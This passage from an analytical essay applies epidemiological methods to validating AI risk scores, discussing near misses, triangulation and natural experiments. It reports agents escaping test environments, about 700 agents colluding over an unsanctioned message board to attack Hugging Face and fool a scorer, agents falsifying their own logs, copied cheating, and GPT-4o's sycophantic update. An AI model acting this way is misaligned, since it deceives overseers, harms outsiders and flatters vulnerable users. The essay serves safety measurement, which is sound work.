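A test can detect such a large difference with very few events. In an earlier study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 2 injury claims in 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. Allowing only for chance in the count of 2, the true ratio of Waymo's claim rate to the human rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.28. That range is wide, but even at 0.28 Waymo's rate would be lower than that of human drivers.

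That mileage is too low to compare deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would more likely than not cause none. By September 2025 Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles, still less than half of the 275 million. Pooling those miles also assumes that years of software changes left the risk about the same.

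None of this validates a risk metric, because the comparison is between one company's cars and human drivers and doesn't use a safety score. To validate a score from, say, a driving simulator, investigators would need several companies whose cars have different scores, each with enough miles to estimate a crash rate. Another billion miles from Waymo alone would make the estimate of its crash rate more precise, but wouldn't show whether companies with better scores have lower crash rates.

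### Near misses

When there are too few crashes to study, researchers usually count near crashes, which are far more common. An American project in the early 2000s fitted about a hundred cars with cameras and sensors and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. If the drivers were split into two equal groups, 69 crashes would be just enough to detect that one group's rate was twice the other's, while 761 near crashes would be enough to detect a rate about 1.2 times as high.

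That gain is real only if near crashes and crashes have the same causes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues checked this with the project's data in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2010). They found that drivers with more near crashes tended to have more crashes. Adding near crashes made estimates of risk more precise but also too low, because a habit that raised the risk of crashing raised the risk of a near crash by less.

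Traffic engineers have long used a similar measure, the number of traffic conflicts, in which a driver brakes or swerves to avoid a collision. *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (Migletz, Glauz and Bauer, 1985) found that some types of conflict predicted the average number of crashes at intersections nearly as accurately as past crash records did. Observers can count conflicts in days, whereas a crash record takes years to build up. A new AI model, like a new intersection, has no record of past incidents.

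Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over or the system hands back control, are harder to defend as a safety measure. California made companies report them every year. In the twelve months to November 2022, Cruise reported 9 in about 863,000 miles and Waymo reported 170 in about 2.9 million, so Cruise's cars went more than five times as far between disengagements. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. One accident can't prove that the ranking was wrong. But a company can lower its count by telling test drivers to intervene later, which makes the tests more dangerous. Most of the figures also come from cars with someone ready to take over, whereas the Cruise car in the accident was driverless.

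The general relationship is

harm rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes harm

Near misses can replace harm in a comparison only if the share of near misses that end in harm is about the same for the systems being compared. Suppose agent A has 1,000 near misses per million tasks, of which 1% end in harm, and agent B has 500, of which 4% do. B has half as many near misses but twice as much harm (20 incidents against 10). The requirement that the shares be similar is another form of Prentice's fourth criterion for a surrogate. Someone has to check it against actual harm at least once, and preferably for several kinds of system.

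For AI agents, the chance that a near miss becomes harm often depends on the environment the model runs in. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the model had been told it was attacking a simulated network, but the faulty connection let it reach real systems. If the connection had been closed, the same actions would have harmed no one outside the test. A count of near misses could therefore indicate a model's readiness to attack, but not which partner would configure a test badly.

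Records of AI near misses exist. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly exceeded what the user wanted, for example by breaking out of a closed test environment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

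A log of this kind would help most if it recorded what stopped each near miss. If a permission check stopped 90 of 100 attempted deletions and luck stopped the other 10, removing the check would have very different consequences than if the check had stopped 10 and luck had stopped 90. The log would also need a count of all tasks, since dozens of incidents could mean a high rate or a very low one.

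### Severe harms with other causes

Near misses involving deleted files are evidence about file deletion, but the harms that worry regulators most may come about in other ways. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control. Those rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. BP had plenty of these injuries to count, and the rates were a sound measure of them, but they were little evidence of whether a tower might overfill with flammable liquid.

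An AI risk score could mislead in the same way. In this invented example, a developer replaces an agent with a more capable one:

| Incidents per million tasks | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Careless errors, such as deleting the wrong file | 100 | 20 |
| Deliberately getting round a security control | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| All incidents | 100.01 | 20.1 |

A score that measures carelessness would correctly predict an 80% fall in incidents, and investigators could confirm the prediction within days, with a narrow interval and no confounding. But severe incidents would become ten times as common over the same period, which the score would not predict.

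Detecting that rise directly would take about nine severe incidents, or some 80 million tasks with each agent. Waiting for nine incidents may be tolerable if they are security breaches, but not if each one kills thousands of people. We therefore can't validate a score against outcomes for the harms where a reliable score would be most useful.

Investigators could still check whether a score's association with harm holds as severity increases before extrapolating to incidents more severe than any in the data. If the association is as strong for moderate incidents as for trivial ones, they have some reason to extrapolate. If it weakens as severity increases, as it might if more severe incidents more often involve deliberate action, extrapolating would be unwise.

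### One severe event

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented severe incident involving AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The 700 cases of an agent attacking a real company amount to one event for estimating how often such attacks happen. The agents had read each other's messages and were working on shared projects to fool the same scorer, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. If the behaviour of any two agents had a correlation of 0.5, 700 agents would provide about as much information as two independent agents.

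One event can still refute a claim that something can't happen, and it can reveal a path to harm that tests leave out. A benchmark that runs each agent alone measures its willingness to cheat alone, but in this incident some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Vaid's experiments, in which agents cheated mostly after seeing a teammate do so, suggest the same gap. Even without an incident rate, testers now have good reason to add scenarios with many agents that can find each other.

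The event is much weaker evidence about whether existing scores work. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype not intended for release, so any score for a released model would have described a different system.

After a disaster, people can also easily find a score that seems to have predicted it. Suppose ten models have scores on 17 benchmarks, the number in Gray Swan's tracker, and none of the benchmarks is related to the disaster. Each benchmark has a one in ten chance of ranking the responsible model worst. If the benchmarks are independent, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁷) that at least one does, and someone could then present that benchmark as a warning that everyone ignored.

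A forecast made in advance would be a fairer test. Suppose one metric had implied a 0.1% chance of such an attack that year and another had implied 10%. An attack would be 100 times as likely under the second forecast, so a single case would be strong evidence for it over the first. A year without an attack would be only 1.1 times as likely under the first. One attack can therefore count heavily against a forecast that is too low, but it takes many quiet years to build comparable support for a low forecast. A score of 4.1% on a cheating benchmark can't be tested this way until someone converts it into a probability of a stated event.

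The evidence about this one case is also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their own record, though only on a small scale. Unlike a driver, who usually can't edit the police report of a crash, a capable agent may be able to edit the log that investigators use to count incidents.

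### Low risk without a catastrophe

Companies have to judge catastrophic risk without any catastrophes to count, and a clean history is almost no help. After three years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is still 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. A judgement that the risk is low must therefore rest on other evidence.

The case on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, a review of how it trained the current models, and its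 alignment tests. Further claims are that safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model were misaligned, and that the company has considered the right threats.

The argument from earlier models relies on a kind of clean record, so the rule of three applies to it. If 20 earlier models had shown no severe misalignment, the upper bound on the chance that the next one would show it would be about 14%. Even that bound assumes the 20 models are independent, and models from one developer are not. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide. It also acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from alignment tests.

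METR reviewed this part of the case in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but their main reason was different. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

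An argument from limited capability doesn't need incident records, because testers can check directly whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. It also doesn't depend on the model's intentions. But each more capable model weakens the argument, and it would have to be replaced by tests of alignment and safeguards, which METR found inadequate. The absence of a catastrophe during this period would not be evidence that a reassuring alignment score was right, because a badly misaligned model of the same ability would probably not have caused one either.

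With so few events, small additions to the evidence can change a rating. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic, citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, had raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low". Reviewers can also interpret the same situation differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on far more private data than the October review. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

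## Triangulation and natural experiments

Catastrophes are too rare to count, but agents delete files and chatbots flatter users often enough for researchers to study the effects with several methods. Each method has a bias that more data won't remove. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) recommend triangulation, which they define as strengthening a causal conclusion by combining results from approaches whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated. Several such studies are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer, even though any one of them may be wrong.

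They set five minimum conditions:

1. Researchers compare at least two approaches, and preferably more, with unrelated main biases.
2. All the approaches address the same causal question.
3. The comparison allows for differences in when the exposure happened and how long it lasted.
4. Researchers name the main biases of each approach.
5. Where possible, they also state which way each bias should push the result. Ideally, some biases push in opposite directions.

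Researchers should write down the expected direction of each bias before they see the results. Otherwise they could accept the results they like and blame bias for the rest. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* accordingly treats triangulation as something researchers plan, by choosing complementary approaches and carrying them out together.

Repeating similar studies doesn't have the same value. Suppose a risk score has no relation to incidents, but journalists are twice as likely to hear about incidents with high-score models. A study of press reports finds a rate ratio of 2, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.8. Combining ten such studies would narrow the interval to about 1.8 to 2.2, and readers would become more confident in a wrong answer. Running several statistical methods on one set of records doesn't help either, because unmeasured confounders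 and recording errors affect them all.

Even different designs can share a bias. Lawlor and colleagues give the example of a trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, and a study of people whose genes act on the same biological pathway as the drugs. If that pathway also affects the heart in some way other than through cholesterol, both studies' estimates of cholesterol's effect will wrongly include that other effect.

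### Blood sugar in pregnancy

One of the worked examples from Lawlor and colleagues asks how much a pregnant woman's blood glucose adds to her baby's weight:

| Approach | Extra birthweight per 1 mmol/l of glucose | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing women with different glucose levels, after adjustment | About 115 g | Too high, if differences in wealth or body weight remain |
| Comparing women who inherited different genes for glucose level | Over 300 g | Slightly too low |
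| Randomised trial of treatment for mild diabetes in pregnancy | Over 300 g | Too high, because nobody tracked glucose in the untreated group |

All three approaches suggest that glucose raises birthweight, but the sizes of their estimates don't fit the expected biases. The estimate most open to confounding was expected to be too high, but it was the lowest. Duration may explain part of this, because the first approach measured glucose once, about three months before birth, while inherited genes act throughout pregnancy. But the trial covered only about the last 11 weeks and still gave a high estimate, which may be too high. Lawlor and colleagues concluded that the question needed more evidence.

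Their example of breastfeeding and children's weight is clearer. In a trial in Belarus, researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group of mothers to breastfeed. Many more of them did, but their children were no slimmer at six or eleven. The most likely bias was that the encouragement also led mothers to adopt other healthy habits. That would have made the children slimmer, so it can't explain why the trial found no effect.

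### Four studies of one score

The same approach could test an AI risk score. Take the buyer's question from earlier: if a company uses an agent with a lower cheating score for the same work, will it lose fewer files? In all four of these possible studies, the outcome is the number of files an agent wrongly deleted per million tasks, but the data come from different places:

| Design | Comparison | Source of the outcome | Main bias | Likely direction |
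|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive versions | The same companies before and after a developer replaces its agent with a lower-scoring version | Developer's logs | Companies give the new version riskier work | Hides a benefit |
| Staggered rollout | Regions that get the new version early and regions that get it later | Insurance claims | The developer starts where customers are improving their safeguards fastest | Exaggerates a benefit |
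| Case-control study | Deployments that lost files and deployments that didn't | Companies' own reports | Companies watch high-scoring agents more closely and notice more of their losses | Exaggerates a benefit |
| Randomised trial | Companies that researchers assign by lot to a lower- or higher-scoring agent | Researchers' checks of backups | Staff take extra care, or use other agents as well | Hides a benefit |

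If all four studies found that the lower-scoring agent halved the losses, no single bias could explain the agreement. If only the rollout and the case-control study found a benefit, the score would probably be of little use to a buyer, because those are the two designs likely to overstate the benefit.

**Successive versions.** Researchers often compare the periods before and after a new version with an interrupted time series, which estimates whether an outcome's level or trend changed at a known date. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) did this for a forum of people with AI partners, around the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Its outcomes were the mood and topics of each day's posts, so it measured how people reacted rather than whether they came to harm.

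Two people using a model under the same version name may encounter different behaviour if they use it at different times. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two sets of tests of GPT-5 through its API. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as many undesirable behaviours as desirable ones. In October the proportions were reversed, so a score from August would have been badly out of date. Results for GPT-4o hardly changed, which suggests that the testing method did not cause the reversal.

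A model's behavior can also depend on how people access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. For one form of it, ChatGPT-5.3 had a rate of 20% through the developer interface and 45% in the chat product. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a higher rate through the developer interface (82%) than in the chat product (43%). Testers mostly use developer interfaces because they are easy to automate, so their scores may not describe the system most users encounter.

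A staggered rollout provides a comparison group for the same weeks. Suppose losses fall from 10 to 7 per million tasks in the early regions, and from 10 to 9 in regions still waiting for the new version. The fall of 1 in the waiting regions must have another cause, such as better backups, so the estimated benefit is 2, not 3. If only 80% of the work in the early regions moved to the new version, the benefit for the work that moved is 2/0.8, or 2.5. This last step assumes that being in an early region affects losses only through the new version.

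How far to trust the result depends on how the developer chose the order of regions. Visontay, Sunderland and colleagues (2022), in *Are there non-linear relationships between alcohol consumption and long-term health?*, reserve the term "natural experiment" for events that assign people at random or nearly so. They call the rest quasi-experiments, in which whatever led to the exposure may also affect the outcome. Drawing the order by lot would take a developer almost no extra effort and would turn a quasi-experiment into something close to a randomized trial.

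**Case-control studies**, the design that first linked smoking to lung cancer, suit rare incidents because investigators start with the incidents they have. Suppose they find 200 deployments that lost files and 400 that did not, matched by number of tasks. A high-scoring agent ran in 120 of the 200 and 160 of the 400. The odds that a deployment used a high-scoring agent are 120/80, or 1.5, in the first group and 160/240, or 0.67, in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. If companies were 1.5 times as likely to notice a loss when they used a high-scoring agent, the odds ratio without that bias would be 1.5.

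Lawlor and colleagues suggest using two control groups with opposite biases. The second group here could be deployments that reported some other fault, such as a corrupted database. Those companies evidently check their systems, which reduces the difference between cases and controls in how likely they are to notice problems. But the agent may have caused some of the corruption too, and that would push the ratio towards 1.

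If the safer agent wrongly deletes 10 files per million tasks, a randomised trial would need about 2.3 million tasks with each agent to detect that the other agent's rate is twice as high. A trial of that size is feasible for a large software company. To test claim 4, that lowering the score lowers the incident rate, researchers would randomly assign companies to use the same agent either with or without the training that lowered its score.

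### Writing out a target trial

When researchers can't run a trial, they can describe the one they would like to run, which epidemiologists call a target trial, and imitate it with existing records. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method for studying how AI affects health. It also sketches a related study of whether a year of chatbot use leads to depression in people aged 13 to 17, specifying who is eligible, how to measure use, what counts as depression, and which confounders to record.

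For the staggered rollout, a target trial might look like this:

| Element | Ideal trial | Imitation from an insurer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Companies that use the older agent on shared files and keep daily backups | The same, judged before the first release date |
| Choices compared | Switch to the lower-scoring agent, or keep the older one, for three months | The same, according to logs of use |
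| Assignment | By lot, for whole companies | By region, with adjustment for type of work and past losses |
| Start of counting | The day of assignment | The first regional release date, for both groups |
| Outcome | Wrongly deleted files, confirmed from backups | Claims for lost files, which reviewers classify without knowing the agent |
| Main analysis | Companies stay in their assigned group, even if they change agents | Companies stay in their region's group, whichever agent they use |

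The rows on timing and analysis prevent a common mistake. Suppose 100 companies switch to the new agent, and 10 of them lose a file in the first week and go back to the old one. An analyst who sorted companies by the agent they were using after three months would find 90 users of the new agent with no losses, and would count the 10 losses against the old agent even though they happened while the companies were using the new one.

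### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill's "experiment" viewpoint covers any action that removes a suspected cause, even if nobody assigns it at random. Leija-Martinez and colleagues, for instance, counted studies of weight-loss surgery as experimental evidence that obesity contributes to asthma. OpenAI accidentally came close to such an experiment when it made ChatGPT much more sycophantic and reversed the change within days.

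OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives, to limit the damage, so nobody had the unmodified update for more than four days. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

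The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) note in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

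The A/B test was probably the best-designed study in the episode. Companies normally assign users to such tests at random, which would have let OpenAI estimate the new version's effect on daily return accurately, but daily return was the wrong outcome to judge it by. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users of the new version were more likely to come back every day, and OpenAI took this as a good sign. Yet when OpenAI and MIT researchers studied ChatGPT users the previous autumn, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used it most. That association doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, but it makes daily return a poor measure of benefit.

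The episode has two strengths as a natural experiment. The dates had nothing to do with users' mental health, so a sudden change in harm that weekend would be hard to attribute to the users themselves. The update was also later withdrawn, so a real effect should appear and then fade.

Its weaknesses are greater:

- OpenAI recorded ratings, patterns of use and complaints, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.
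- The company restored a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. The comparison is therefore between more and less sycophancy, which would make any harm look smaller.
- Almost everyone got the update at once, so there was no large group of ChatGPT users without it.
- The harms in question often take longer than a weekend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Some people were affected for weeks or months, and strange reports had reached OpenAI in March.
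- Users quickly noticed the flattery and began testing it with absurd business ideas, which changed the conversations themselves.

OpenAI had enough users to detect a modest rise in possible signs of psychosis or mania. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed such signs. If that was the usual rate and the update raised it by a fifth, a sample of a million users would contain about 700 cases before the update and 840 during it. The difference is 3.6 times its standard error, far more than chance would normally produce. OpenAI could still look for such a rise if it has kept the conversations. It would have to adjust for how much users wrote, because a chattier model prompts people to write more, and a search is more likely to find signs in more text.

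### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Social media provides a record that doesn't depend on OpenAI's logs. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts to a ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to the chatbot grew from 0.6% of the total in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The peak at first looks like an effect of the update, and the later decline like an effect of its withdrawal.

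But the rise had begun in May 2024, when OpenAI released the original GPT-4o, so anyone who compared April 2025 with the year before would wrongly attribute the whole trend to the update. Dai and colleagues also averaged the daily figures over 30 days, so even if the share of such posts had doubled for four days, the average would have risen by only about 13%. Their method suits slow changes, and they make no formal causal claim about any release.

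Their results are more useful as a warning. A monitoring method that used only the posts available at the time would have raised an alert about therapy-related use in late October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. However, more posts on a subject may mean only that people find it worth discussing, and many of these posts described good experiences.

Medical records measure harm more directly. Researchers in Denmark searched psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". PsyPost reported that they found 181 notes on 126 patients and judged that 38 of the patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. The doctors who wrote the notes had no connection to a developer's data, but 38 patients are too few to detect the effect of one weekend. Aarhus University's *New research* adds that such notes became more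 common over time, which could reflect more harm, more use of chatbots or more doctors asking about them.

So if OpenAI analysed its logs, the episode could become a natural experiment on short-term behaviour, such as how often ChatGPT endorsed a bad idea. It can't measure lasting harm, and it can't validate a sycophancy score because OpenAI had none before the release. Testers could run an old, fixed test such as Anthropic's on both versions if OpenAI has kept them, but that would add just one comparison. The episode does count against a broader inference people often draw, that a model with good test scores has no serious fault.

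### Users who differ and affect one another

Parikh and colleagues see many more opportunities of this kind. When a platform changes its safety filters or a government passes a law on AI, people's exposure shifts for reasons outside their control, and researchers can check whether their health changes too. Updates to models and differences between countries' rules offer similar comparisons.

The reason for a change can bias a before-and-after comparison. Companies often tighten filters after a run of incidents, and an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a better one even if no one intervenes. This is less of a problem for a law with a fixed starting date, though companies may comply early.

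Parikh and colleagues also warn that AI breaks two assumptions behind most causal studies. One is that everyone in a group receives the same treatment. A chatbot adapts to each person, so a year of daily use is a different exposure for every user. Researchers can still estimate the average effect of being given one version instead of another, but that average depends on who the users are. Suppose a sycophantic update causes 10 extra crises per 100,000 vulnerable users and none among other users. The update would cause 1 extra crisis per 100,000 users on a service where 10% of users are vulnerable, and 3 on a service where 30% are.

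The other assumption is that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, which is false when agents share files. Suppose team A uses agent A, which wrongly deletes 10 files per million tasks, and team B uses agent B, which wrongly deletes 20. If half of each agent's deletions hit the other team's files, team A loses 5 files to its own agent and 10 to agent B, while team B loses 10 to its own agent and 5 to agent A. Both teams lose 15, so a study that counts losses by team finds no difference between the agents, even though agent B wrongly deletes twice as many files. Agents can also pick up cheating from teammates, as Vaid's experiments showed. The target trial assigns whole companies because of these spillovers.

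AI can also affect people who never use it, for example when an algorithm decides their insurance claim. Parikh and colleagues say that relying on platforms' data is like studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. They know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health.

### From benchmarks to a laboratory

Researchers have begun running trials to test whether benchmark results carry over to what people can do. Language models do well on biology benchmarks, which has raised the concern that they could help beginners acquire dangerous skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. They worked on laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the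 summer of 2025, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so with only nine successes the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models had not substantially increased completion but may have helped modestly.

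The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies used different people and tasks, so the move from screen to laboratory may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason not to treat success on a screen as a measure of what someone can do in a laboratory.

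Neither result validates or refutes a particular benchmark. Participants in the laboratory trial could use any of several models, so the trial compared access to models with no access. To test a benchmark's ranking, researchers would have to assign people to models with different scores and see whether people with the higher-scoring models did better. The trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

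### Dependence on developers' data

A sceptic could object that triangulation works in medicine because hospitals, registries and trials collect their data separately, whereas most AI evidence comes from the developers. Parikh and colleagues themselves note that AI companies control the data others need to study their products. If a company's logs miss certain incidents, studies of successive versions, staggered rollouts and deployments could all agree because they share the same gap.

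Designs that use the same data source don't always share a bias. As with press reports, gaps in a developer's logs distort the incident ratio between two agents only if the logs miss a larger share of one agent's incidents, for example because a newer agent hides its mistakes better. Every design that relied on those logs would then make the newer agent look safer than it was.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose each of four studies has a 90% chance of finding an effect if there is one and a 20% chance if there isn't. If their errors are independent, agreement among all four is (0.9/0.2)⁴, or about 410, times as likely when the effect is real. Now add a 10% chance that the developer's logs have a flaw that would make all four find an effect regardless. Agreement is then only about 7 times as likely when the effect is real:

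(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9⁴) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 7

If one of the four studies used separate data, the figure would rise to about 32. The objection is therefore largely right about studies that share a developer's logs, but adding a single independent study answers much of it.

Sources outside the companies can share biases. News stories about chatbots and delusions may prompt people to post about their experiences, doctors to ask patients about chatbots, and families to contact reporters. The forum posts, the Danish notes and the cases in the New York Times could then all increase together without any change in harm. The forum evidence is also not completely independent of OpenAI, since Dai and colleagues used its models to sort and label the posts. And doctors' notes seldom record which version of a model the patient was using, and only the developer may know.

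Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues avoid most of these problems, because the researchers chose who used the models and judged the results themselves. But researchers can run such trials only on outcomes that are safe to allow. For example, they can let an agent delete backed-up files, but they can't assign people to a chatbot they expect to worsen delusions.
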